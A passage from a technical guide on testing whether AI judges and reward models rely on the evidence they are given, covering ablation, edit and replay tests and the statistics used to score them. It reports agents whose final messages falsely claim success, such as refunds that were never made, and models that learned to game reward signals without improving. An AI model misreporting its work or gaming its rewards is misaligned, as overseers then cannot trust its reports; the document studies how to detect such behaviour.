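Sun and colleagues suspect that newer models may be worse judges in this respect, partly because GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy than any other model they tested when it had to ignore a conflicting passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. But in that task GPT-5.2 followed a passage it should have ignored, whereas GPT-4o as a judge ignored a reference it should have followed. A separate task, answering from the passage alone, is closer to what a judge does, and GPT-5.2 scored about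 31 points lower on it with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. Even that is weak evidence about grading, because GPT-5 graded well against false references in Lee and colleagues' tests.

Selvam and Ghosh used their edited passages to produce errors for judges to find. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the edited passages, and the same three models then judged every answer against the original passages. About half of the answers adopted the false fact, such as the 35% rise in attendance. On validated edits, the judges flagged an error in 84.6% of their verdicts on answers that had adopted the false fact.

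This recall doesn't measure how much the judges used the passages. They saw the true passages, which gave 48%, but a judge that already remembered that figure could have rejected 35% without reading them. Selvam and Ghosh report no run in which the judges graded without passages. The nearest evidence is which passage the judges cited when they flagged an error. In 94.0% to 98.5% of those cases, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer, it was one that the edit had changed. The judges could evidently find the relevant passage, but they may have looked for it only after recognising the error from memory.

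Two more runs on the same answers would show whether the judges use the passages. Withholding the passages would show how many of the errors the judges can catch from stored knowledge. Supplying the edited passages would make 35% the correct answer, so a judge that follows the passages would accept it, while a judge that relies on memory would still reject it. The answers and both sets of passages already exist, so only the grading would be new.

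### Changing the numbers in a maths problem

When a reward model scores a worked solution, its evidence is the problem statement. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* compared three changes to that statement, using reward models from 2024: deleting it, exchanging it with another solution's problem, and replacing its numbers with random ones. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per problem and measured how far each score moved in either direction. Deletion moved the scores least, exchanging problems more, and changing the numbers most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

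They also tested how well the reward models pick the best of several solutions to a problem. An outcome reward model learns from whether final answers are right, and a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Original problem | Problem deleted | Problem exchanged |
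|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, process | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the problem lowered the smallest model's score by 0.4 points, from 66.5% to 66.1%. But choosing among 16 solutions had raised that score by only 2.1 points, so deletion removed about a fifth of the gain. The Llama models had gained more from selection, and deletion lowered their scores by 3.0 and 1.9 points, roughly a quarter of the gain. With exchanged problems, they scored lower than with no selection.

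Changing the numbers in the problem had the largest effect on scores. A model that ignored the problem would have given the same score whatever the numbers were, so these reward models do compare the problem with the solution when the problem is present. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem.

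A good grader could produce the whole pattern, a small effect from deletion and a large one from the edit, if the solution restates its problem. Suppose a problem says that Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5, and the solution begins "Ana starts with 12 apples and gives away 5, so 12 − 5 = 7". If the tester deletes the problem, the solution still contains everything needed to check the subtraction, so a careful grader would keep its score high. If the tester changes 12 to 30 in the problem, the solution contradicts it and the score should fall.

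The study does not test this explanation. A tester could test it by removing the restated facts from the solutions, leaving only "so the answer is 7". If deleting the problem then changed the scores much more, the grader had been using the restated facts in place of the problem. Shortening a solution can change its score by itself, so the tester should also score the shortened solutions with the problem present.

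An average of absolute score changes would also treat a rise and a fall alike. After the numbers change, the score of a previously correct solution should usually fall, while that of a wrong solution should stay low. Random numbers can make a problem impossible, for instance by having Ana give away more apples than she has, so a score may fall because the problem no longer makes sense. A cleaner test would use new numbers that keep the problem solvable and add a correct solution to the edited version. The reward model should then score the old solution higher with the old problem and the new solution higher with the new one.

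In other tasks, the response may reveal much less about the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had graders score responses to everyday requests with the original prompt, then with one generic instruction in its place. Across the graders, the correlation between the average score of each prompt's responses and their average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Without the real prompts, the graders' scores barely indicated which requests had received good responses. This correlation compares different prompts, so it does not show whether the graders would still have picked the better of two responses to the same request.

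## Testing graders of code and agent runs

Programs and software agents produce much of the evidence used to grade them, whereas a summary is checked against a source document that already exists. For a program, the evidence includes test results, printed output, error messages and screenshots. For an agent, it includes the responses of the tools it called and the final state of what it worked on, such as a database or a folder of code.

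An agent also gives its own account of its work, in its reasoning and in the message that reports the result. That account is part of the response under review, and it may be false. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, has a prompt for judging coding agents that lists the tool records, test results and actual code changes separately from the agent's report. The judge must then decide whether the report is truthful.

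Without test results, a grader may rely on the agent's account of its work. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined graders that read a coding agent's run but do not execute the code. These graders relied more on the agent's written thoughts than on the patch, the code change that determines whether the run succeeded.

### Judging programs with and without their output

In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) found with the MARCH pipeline that two programs solving the same problem may give a judge no evidence to tell them apart. Running the programs can supply that evidence.

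*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people run and try out two programs written by language models, then vote for the better one. About 4,700 of the votes make up BigCodeReward, a benchmark for judges. The judge reads the user's requests and both final responses, then picks one response or declares a tie. In one condition it also receives the execution results, which may be text logs, plots or screenshots. The table gives the percentage agreement with the votes.

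| Judge | Without execution results | With them | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | +9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9 | 62.2 | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.8 | 60.1 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.3 | 64.5 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.0 | 61.9 | +5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | +4.4 |
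| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0 | 55.2 | +2.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.2 | 46.2 | +2.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 49.0 | 50.7 | +1.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges gained, though five of those lost a little on one of the six programming topics. The other two, both InternVL3 models, did much worse. The larger one fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving, where programs often just print text. It therefore probably has trouble with screenshots rather than with execution results in general.

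The gains may understate how useful execution is, because voters could click through a program while the judges received static results. The votes also depend on more than what the program does. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points to readability, efficiency and ease of maintenance.

A judge that reads code without running it can miss faults visible in the code itself. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) had Qwen2.5 72B grade answers to 421 coding problems. The judge saw a reference solution for each problem but no execution results. For unknown reasons, one of the models that wrote the answers produced invalid Python in 66.9% of its attempts, nearly always because of a mismatched closing bracket. The judge accepted 60.6% of these invalid programs, none of which passed the execution tests, and 83.4% of the valid ones.

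Fetanat also added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of another model's answers. The judge's score moved by at most 0.24 points. But that score estimates how often the judge accepts at least one of 32 attempts, so many individual verdicts could have changed without affecting it. Comparing the verdicts on each answer with and without the bracket would have been more informative.

### Falsifying test results

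In an edit test on a code judge, the tester could change a test result from "pass" to "fail". One failure can be stronger evidence about a patch than one pass. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reviewed patches using generated tests that failed on the original code. Rejecting a patch that still failed such a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time, because one test covers much less than a full suite. A judge that rejects a patch after one failure therefore doesn't have to accept it after one pass.

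Two studies from 2026 gave falsified tool output to agents rather than graders. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) altered the output of a code executor. Across 355 runs where the agent adopted the false output, its reasoning mentioned some kind of conflict in 312 and contained the correct value in 259. No final answer warned the user that the tool might be unreliable, so a grader that read only those answers would have seen no sign of the problem.

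*When Tools Lie* (2026) replaced at most one tool result per run with incorrect values and excluded 27 runs in which the agent never called the targeted tool. Tests of graders need a similar check that the false result appears in the grader's input.

A log falsified to show a failed test also contradicts the program when the code is correct, so a judge that works out that the code should have passed may be right to distrust the log. The tester can avoid this by planting a bug in the program and rerunning the tests to produce a real failure.

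### Removing parts of an agent's run

A removal test can leave the run unchanged and alter only what the grader sees. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) does this with finished runs, for example by hiding the steps of a delegated task. It then restores exactly those steps. If the original verdict returns, the missing steps probably caused the change in verdict.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, removed the agent's own account of what it had done from the judges' input. The runs came from simulated customer service, where agents sometimes announced a refund that the database did not contain. Five judges had to tell these false successes from real ones. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5.

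Given the full run, the five judges scored between 0.478 and 0.576. Deleting the agent's closing message raised the scores of four judges, but the best reached only 0.640. When everything the agent wrote was deleted, leaving the user's requests and the tool outputs, the best score was 0.605. The agent's words misled some judges, but even without them the judges were not good at reading the tool records.

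Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it, because supplying the full task specification barely helped. But the specification describes the required result, not the final state of the database. Giving the judges that final state as well would test whether they can compare the two.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence that judges received about phone agents' runs. GPT-5 mini judged 87.1% of the runs correctly from three screenshots. Its accuracy was 86.7% with lists of the on-screen elements added, 88.8% with the agent's reasoning added, and 89.9% with both. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 84.1% across the same four inputs.

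The lists repeat much of what a screenshot contains, so their small effect does not mean that the judge cannot use them. Another method in the study works mainly from text lists and reached 79.0% to 88.2% across five models. Every condition in the comparison above kept the screenshots, so the comparison also does not show how much the judges needed them. To measure how much a judge uses the screen, a tester would have to remove the screenshots and the lists together.

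### Why edits need a replay

Editing an agent's run is harder than editing a document because later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a support agent looks up the refund policy for a product, and the tester replaces the product code in the log with an invented one. The log now shows the lookup returning a policy for a product that does not exist. A judge might flag the run because of that response, even if it would never notice an agent inventing a code.

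*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this by replaying the edited run. It changes one step in the list of tool calls, resets the simulated environment and executes the whole list again. The environment produces every tool response, so looking up the invented code returns an error.

A replay does not update the agent's reply. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the environment refunded the full price while the reply still stated the smaller, authorised amount. When a language model handled such requests itself, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had paid. A judge that sees the steps can therefore use the mismatch as an extra clue that real runs would not contain.

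### One fault per run

Mohammadi's environment is a refund support desk with seven tools. A fixed script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, either refunds the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. The payment tool does not enforce the eligibility check, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

The test set contains 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 300 with a single planted fault, 50 for each of six fault types. Mohammadi made each faulty run from a clean parent run. Because the script is correct by construction, the labels need no human annotators.

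Five judges graded the runs. The first is a program that applies eight fixed rules. The second is Qwen2.5 14B, given only the customer's request and the final reply. The third is the same model, given every step and instructed to check each one. The fourth is Llama 3.1 8B, which checks each step in the same way. The fifth takes a majority vote over three runs of the third judge.

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, rewards a judge for flagging everything. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the same runs without the fault:

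paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

A judge scores +1 if it always separates the faulty run from its clean parent, and 0 if its verdicts do not depend on the fault. In the main experiment, 251 of the 300 faulty runs had a parent among the 100 clean runs, and the measure uses only those pairs.

| Judge | Recall, 300 faults | False alarms, 100 clean runs | Pairs with only the fault flagged | Pairs with only the parent flagged | Paired discrimination |
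|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 66.7% | 0% | 151 | 0 | +0.602 |
| 14B, reply only | 61.3% | 33% | 43 | 2 | +0.163 |
| 14B, checks each step | 85.7% | 0% | 208 | 0 | +0.829 |
| 8B, checks each step | 99.0% | 100% | 0 | 3 | −0.012 |
| 14B, majority of three | 84.3% | 1% | 204 | 0 | +0.813 |

The 8B judge has the highest recall of the five graders, but it flagged every clean run. It passed the faulty run in the three pairs where its verdicts differed, so its score is (0 − 3)/251, or −0.012. The reply-only judge scores (43 − 2)/251, or +0.163, and the 14B step checker scores 208/251, or +0.829.

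Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall would have given the reply-only judge a score of 0.283 instead of 0.163. That judge flags clean refunds much more often than most clean escalations, and refund cases account for a larger share of the faults than of the clean runs. Pairing corrects for this by comparing each fault with its own parent.

Each pair has one run the grader should flag and one it should pass, so accuracy over the pairs is ½ + ½ × paired discrimination. Accuracy is 49.4% for the 8B judge, 58.2% for the reply-only judge and 91.4% for the 14B step checker.

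The log evidently influenced which step the 8B judge named as faulty, but hardly ever whether it flagged the run. The judge named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Always naming the same step would have been right for at most a third of the faults.

### Faults that never reach the judge

Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge receives the same input for the faulty run and its parent. If it flags that input with probability p, its expected paired discrimination is p − p = 0, however capable the model is.

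| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge, recall | Reply-only judge, paired | 14B step checker, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Looks up an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | +1.00 |
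| Stops early with a holding message | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The judge reached 76% recall on unauthorised refunds only by repeating its verdicts on clean replies, not by detecting the faults. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds and none of the 50 clean escalations in three of the scenarios, so its recall depends on which replies contain the faults. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, recall on these four types dropped to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

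Separating faults by their consequences does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing action, and 45% of the rest. With pairing, the scores are +0.393 and +0.048 respectively, and both come entirely from the two fault types that change the reply.

The zero applies only to judges that are given just the request and the reply. A judge that can query the database might detect the same faults. Even when a fault is in the input, it doesn't always affect the verdict. The 14B step checker was given every invented promise along with the tool responses that failed to support it, but it caught only 9 of 50. It flagged the promise of an apology voucher in all 8 cases, but the other three promises in only 1 of 42.

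### Separating the view from the instruction

Mohammadi gave the two 14B judges different inputs and different instructions. A later experiment tested all four combinations of input and instructions with the same output format, and added the missing clean parents so that all 300 faults had a pair. Mohammadi published predictions before running it.

| What the judge sees | What it must do | False alarms, 141 clean runs | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed | Paired, all faults |
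|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.46 | +0.15 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.16 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.66 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.84 |

Most of the difference comes from showing the judge the steps. Without them, the judge cannot find a fault that does not appear in the reply, whichever instruction it is given. The −0.01 comes from a single pair in which the judge gave different verdicts on identical input, so it reflects noise.

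The instructions also affect which faults the model catches. When it could see all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount. However, it caught only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. Telling it to check each step raised both to 50. Seeing the steps made no measurable difference for faults that change the reply.

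### From planted faults to real ones

These effect sizes come from one simulated support desk and two small models released in 2024. The main experiment had only 100 clean runs, so zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a 3.6% false-alarm rate would make almost half of the step checker's flags wrong.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than an agent's own. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13, all of them cases where the agent stopped too early. The judge that was given every step and checked each one flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. Unlike any of the planted faults, the seven it missed all ended after the order lookup with a reply that read as if the agent had resolved the case.

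## Turning changed verdicts into a score

Paired discrimination suits tests with planted faults because the tester knows which of the two runs the grader should flag. Other ablation tests need other scores, and the choice matters because two graders can get similar results on one score and differ widely on another.

| Score | Calculation | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy with the evidence minus blind accuracy | How much the evidence improves agreement with the labels | Corrections and new errors cancel, or few cases need the evidence |
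| Verdict-change rate | Share of cases whose verdict differs | How often altering the evidence changes the outcome | Noise also changes verdicts, and wrong changes count as much as right ones |
| Signed score shift | Average score with the original evidence minus average score with the altered evidence | How far scores move, and in which direction | Opposite shifts cancel, and a shift shared by all responses leaves their order unchanged |
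| Rank correlation | Correlation between the original and altered orderings of the same responses | Whether the grader still ranks the responses the same way | It misses a shift shared by all responses, and noise can reorder near-ties |
| Chance-corrected blind retention | (Blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the evidence − chance) | The share of above-chance accuracy that remains without the evidence | It is unstable when accuracy with the evidence is close to chance, and it hides changes that cancel |

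The image reliance score and the reference-swap gap are both differences between two accuracies, but a judge that follows the evidence it is given scores zero on the reference-swap gap.

Score shifts and rank correlations suit reward models, which return numbers. If an ablation lowers every response's score by the same amount, neither the rank correlation nor the gap between two responses' scores will show the drop, so a developer who filters responses by score also needs the score shift.

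In an edit test, the tester should count a shift as positive when it goes in the predicted direction. Otherwise, if a grader correctly raises half of its scores and lowers the other half, its average shift could be zero.

### Correcting for guesses

Blind retention is 0 when a model without the evidence does no better than guessing, and 1 when it scores as well as it does with the evidence. Ye and colleagues used it to distinguish BLINK from MathVerse, and the table adds two benchmarks on which they tested the same model. All the questions were multiple-choice. Accuracies are in percent, and gaps are in percentage points.

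| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Gap | Raw ratio | Corrected retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 8.4 | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 7.1 | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 0.47 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

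BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios and accuracy gaps, but chance accuracy is much higher on BLINK. The model's blind accuracy is therefore only 3.2 points above chance on BLINK, compared with 13.4 points on MathVerse. On MMVP, the raw ratio of 0.76 comes entirely from guessing.

Retention depends on the value chosen for chance. HallusionBench has yes/no questions, but a model can also write something other than "yes" or "no". Retention on HallusionBench is 0.79 if chance is set to zero and −0.26 if it is set to 50%.

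The formula also gives unusable results for models that score below or barely above chance. On one set of multiple-choice questions with a chance level of 26.8%, Google's Gemma 3 scored 13.5% with images, so its retention is undefined. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4%, which gave a retention of −2.44 with an interval from −18.0 to 6.5. In such cases the tester should report the two accuracies and leave out the ratio.

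Retention is also useless on two-sided cases. Blind accuracy there is 50% by design, so every grader that beats chance with the evidence has a retention of zero.

### A worked audit

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 preference pairs and must always choose one of the two responses. It gets 660 right with the evidence and 650 without it. When the tester removes the evidence, 110 verdicts go from right to wrong and 100 go from wrong to right. When the tester keeps the evidence and repeats the run, 60 verdicts change.

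| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | (110 − 100) / 1,000 | 1 point |
| Blind retention | (0.65 − 0.50) / (0.66 − 0.50) | 0.94 |
| Verdict-change rate | (110 + 100) / 1,000 | 21% |
| Noise floor | 60 / 1,000 | 6% |

The evidence is changing the judge's verdicts without making them noticeably more accurate. The verdict-change rate is more than three times the noise floor, but the evidence corrected 110 verdicts and made 100 correct ones wrong, so a changed verdict was right only 52% of the time. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the gap and the retention suggest a judge that hardly uses its evidence.

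The 95% interval for the gap is about 1 ± 2.8 points. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(210 − 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0145,

and 1.96 standard errors make 2.8 points. The evidence could therefore be improving accuracy by almost 4 points or reducing it by almost 2. The retention figure is just as uncertain, with an interval from roughly 0.77 to 1.11.

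A second judge could have the same two accuracies but behave very differently. Suppose it always gives the same verdict on identical input, and removing the evidence turns 12 right verdicts wrong and 2 wrong verdicts right. Its gap is also 1 point and its retention 0.94, but only 1.4% of its verdicts change. It rarely uses the evidence, and when it does, the evidence usually helps.

The first judge may be misreading the evidence, the evidence may not settle many of the cases, or some labels may be wrong. Reading a sample of the 210 changed cases would help distinguish these explanations. The tester can also give the judge unrelated photographs and compare those verdicts with the ones it gave without a photograph. If about 21% differ again, the presence of a photograph may matter more to this judge than its content.

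Removal and swap tests can give different scores for the same model, as Lin (2026) found in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*. On questions about music videos, switching to a model that also accepts sound raised accuracy by 15.1 points. The new model kept 92% of that gain with the soundtrack silenced, but only 69% with another video's soundtrack. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the model rather than from the soundtrack.

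Lin also corrected an earlier result, because a condition meant to add transcripts to the input had added no text for two of the datasets. In an ablation, the same fault would produce a gap of zero for any grader, so the tester should count how many inputs contained the evidence.

### Repeated runs and the noise floor

A judge can change its verdict on identical input even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical input at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with a fixed baseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. A 5% change in verdicts after removing the evidence would therefore be a clear effect for Haiku but indistinguishable from noise for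 Gemini.

A published flip rate can differ from the noise floor. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each, and found a mean flip rate of 13.6%, where the flip rate is the share of a pair's runs that differ from its most common verdict. If 14% of a pair's runs differ from that verdict and there are no ties, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips may come from position.

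The tester should measure the noise floor both with and without the evidence, because a judge's verdicts may vary more when it has less information. If the floor is 6% with the evidence and 14% without, noise alone would change about 10% of verdicts between the two conditions.

Subtracting the noise floor from the verdict-change rate slightly understates the effect of the evidence, because noise also reverses some real changes. If every case is equally noisy, with a floor f, and the observed change rate is v, then the share of cases whose usual verdict changes is

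(v − f) / (1 − 2f).

For the worked audit, this gives 0.15/0.88, or about 17%. The noise comes mostly from a few close cases. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

Repeating each run reduces the noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The tester can measure an accuracy gap without a stable verdict on every case by taking the share of runs in which the judge was right on each case, then averaging the differences across cases.

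Each extra run helps less than the one before. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a second run cuts the variance of a benchmark score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from differences between the questions. Grading 2,000 cases once is therefore usually better than grading 1,000 cases twice, if the extra cases exist. When cases are scarce, repeated runs can still help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many comparisons of language models on shared questions, noise from repeated answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions.

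### Both response orders

Without the evidence, a judge may have little to go on except the order of the responses. Suppose it then always picks the first response, and the better response comes first in 60% of pairs. Its blind accuracy is 60%, which makes the gap between its accuracy with and without the evidence too small. Grading every pair in both orders brings blind accuracy to 50%.

Judges differ in how much the order of the responses affects them. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o mini chose the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the flip rate was almost the same in both orders (2.86% and 2.89%), so repeated runs in one order would not reveal a steady preference for a position.

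The tester should show the judge each pair of responses in both orders, with and without the evidence, and record which response won rather than which position. If the judge picks a different response in each order, one of its two verdicts is right, so the pair counts as half right.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test checks whether the evidence corrects more verdicts than it spoils. It uses only the cases on which the judge is right in one condition and wrong in the other:

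(b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 100)² / 210 ≈ 0.48.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.49, so if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time. The test does not check whether the evidence affects verdicts at all. The tester checks that by comparing the verdict-change rate with the noise floor on the same cases.

A p-value of 0.49 also doesn't prove that the gap is zero. To support a claim that the gap is negligible, the tester can choose a margin in advance and run an equivalence test. At the usual 5% level, the gap passes if its 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. In the audit, that interval runs from −1.4 to 3.4 points, so the gap passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2.

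If the judge can also return a tie or "no problem found", a single change rate combines several kinds of change. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tested how judges of biased text respond to noisy input, separately counts verdicts that change from neutral to biased, from biased to neutral, and from one direction of bias to the other. The same breakdown would show whether removing the evidence makes a judge reverse its choices or decline to choose.

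#### Bootstrap by source case

The interval above treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, but pairs that share a photograph or document are not, because a judge that misreads it may get all of them wrong. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The tester can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole source cases. If the audit used 250 photographs with four pairs each, the tester would:

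1. Draw 250 photographs at random, allowing repeats.
2. Include all four pairs for each photograph drawn, with their verdicts from both conditions.
3. Recalculate every score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If changes in correctness had a correlation of 0.3 between pairs that share a photograph, the interval for the gap would widen from about ±2.8 to ±3.9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also runs its comparison on two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. The equivalent check for a grader is to apply the full analysis to two identically configured runs that both include the evidence.

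#### Sample size for a 2-point gap

The number of pairs needed depends on how many verdicts change as well as on the size of the gap. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired data. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ, it comes to

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where d is the share of cases on which the judge is right in only one condition.

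| Share right in only one condition | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 1,950 |
| 21% | about 4,100 |

With 1,000 pairs and 21% of verdicts changing, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more. Repeated runs would help by removing some of the changes caused by noise.

A calculation for two independent samples would require about 8,900 pairs in each condition, more than twice as many as the paired design. Kotawala also warns against underestimating the sample size. Some common calculators lead to half the correct number if the user multiplies the figure for one independent sample by 1 minus the correlation. In one example, this gave 515 cases instead of 1,028.

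Small samples can give the wrong sign for a difference between two methods. Lin drew random sets of 200 questions from a set of 900 and recalculated a small difference each time. In 35.8% of the draws, the difference had the opposite sign from the full set. With 200 questions, Lin could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points.

### Reporting by subgroup

An overall gap near zero may combine a subgroup where the evidence helps with one where it does harm. Suppose the worked audit contained charts and photographs:

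| Evidence | Pairs | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled | Gap, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 200 | 35 | 10 | +12.5 | 6.2 to 18.8 |
| Photographs | 800 | 75 | 90 | −1.9 | −5.0 to 1.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 100 | +1.0 | −1.8 to 3.8 |

Seeing charts improves the judge's verdicts, and only photographs change its verdicts without improving them. A developer could reasonably use this judge for charts, but would not have guessed that from the overall score.

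Small subgroups need more caution because McNemar's test can detect only large imbalances in them. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, reports only an interval for any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs. By its calculations, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an imbalance among nine changed outcomes only if the split is about 91% to 9%. With 30 changed outcomes, it has the same chance of detecting a 75% to 25% split.

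Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Among 20 subgroups with no real effect, on average one will appear significant at the 5% level. The tester should choose the subgroups before looking at the results and correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies standard corrections.

### Using an ablation score as a reward

A developer might try to improve a grader by rewarding it when its verdict changes after the evidence is removed, but the grader could earn that reward by answering at random whenever evidence is missing. Two studies from 2026 tested related rewards on models being trained to answer questions, so they offer only indirect evidence about graders.

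Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied omni-modal models, which accept images and sound as well as text. When asked which instrument is playing, such a model may name the one in the picture. The researchers took two clips with different answers to the same question and combined each image with each soundtrack. They then measured how far swapping the image or the sound changed the model's preference between the two answers, and defined

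shortcut index = |image effect| / (|sound effect| + |image effect|).

The index should be 0 for a question about sound. It was close to 0.5 for the models tested, so the image mattered about as much as the sound.

Six reinforcement learning designs failed to remove the shortcut. Four added a reward from a judge that assessed the model's description of the image and sound. Three of these increased the effect of the image, and the fourth was inconclusive on a smaller sample. In one design, the judge gave credit for the visual description about three times as often as for the sound description, although both had equal weight. The fifth rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. The sixth added swapped clips to the training data and lowered the index by only 0.021.

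None of the six used the ablation result itself as the reward. Ma and Lin considered a reward for answers that changed when the sound was swapped and stayed the same when the image was swapped. In a check on 179 prompts with four outputs each, no output would have earned this reward. Once the model had written its reasoning, its preference between answers depended far more on that text than on the image or sound.

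Supervised training on the swapped clips worked much better. For questions about sound, the researchers labelled each combination with the answer that matched its soundtrack, and for questions about images, with the answer that matched its image. On held-out test questions, the index for sound fell from 0.56 to 0.22. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to a model's written reasoning. Earlier methods cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, then measured whether the final answer changed. When the researchers added scores from these methods to the reward for correct answers, the model learned to raise the scores without reasoning better.

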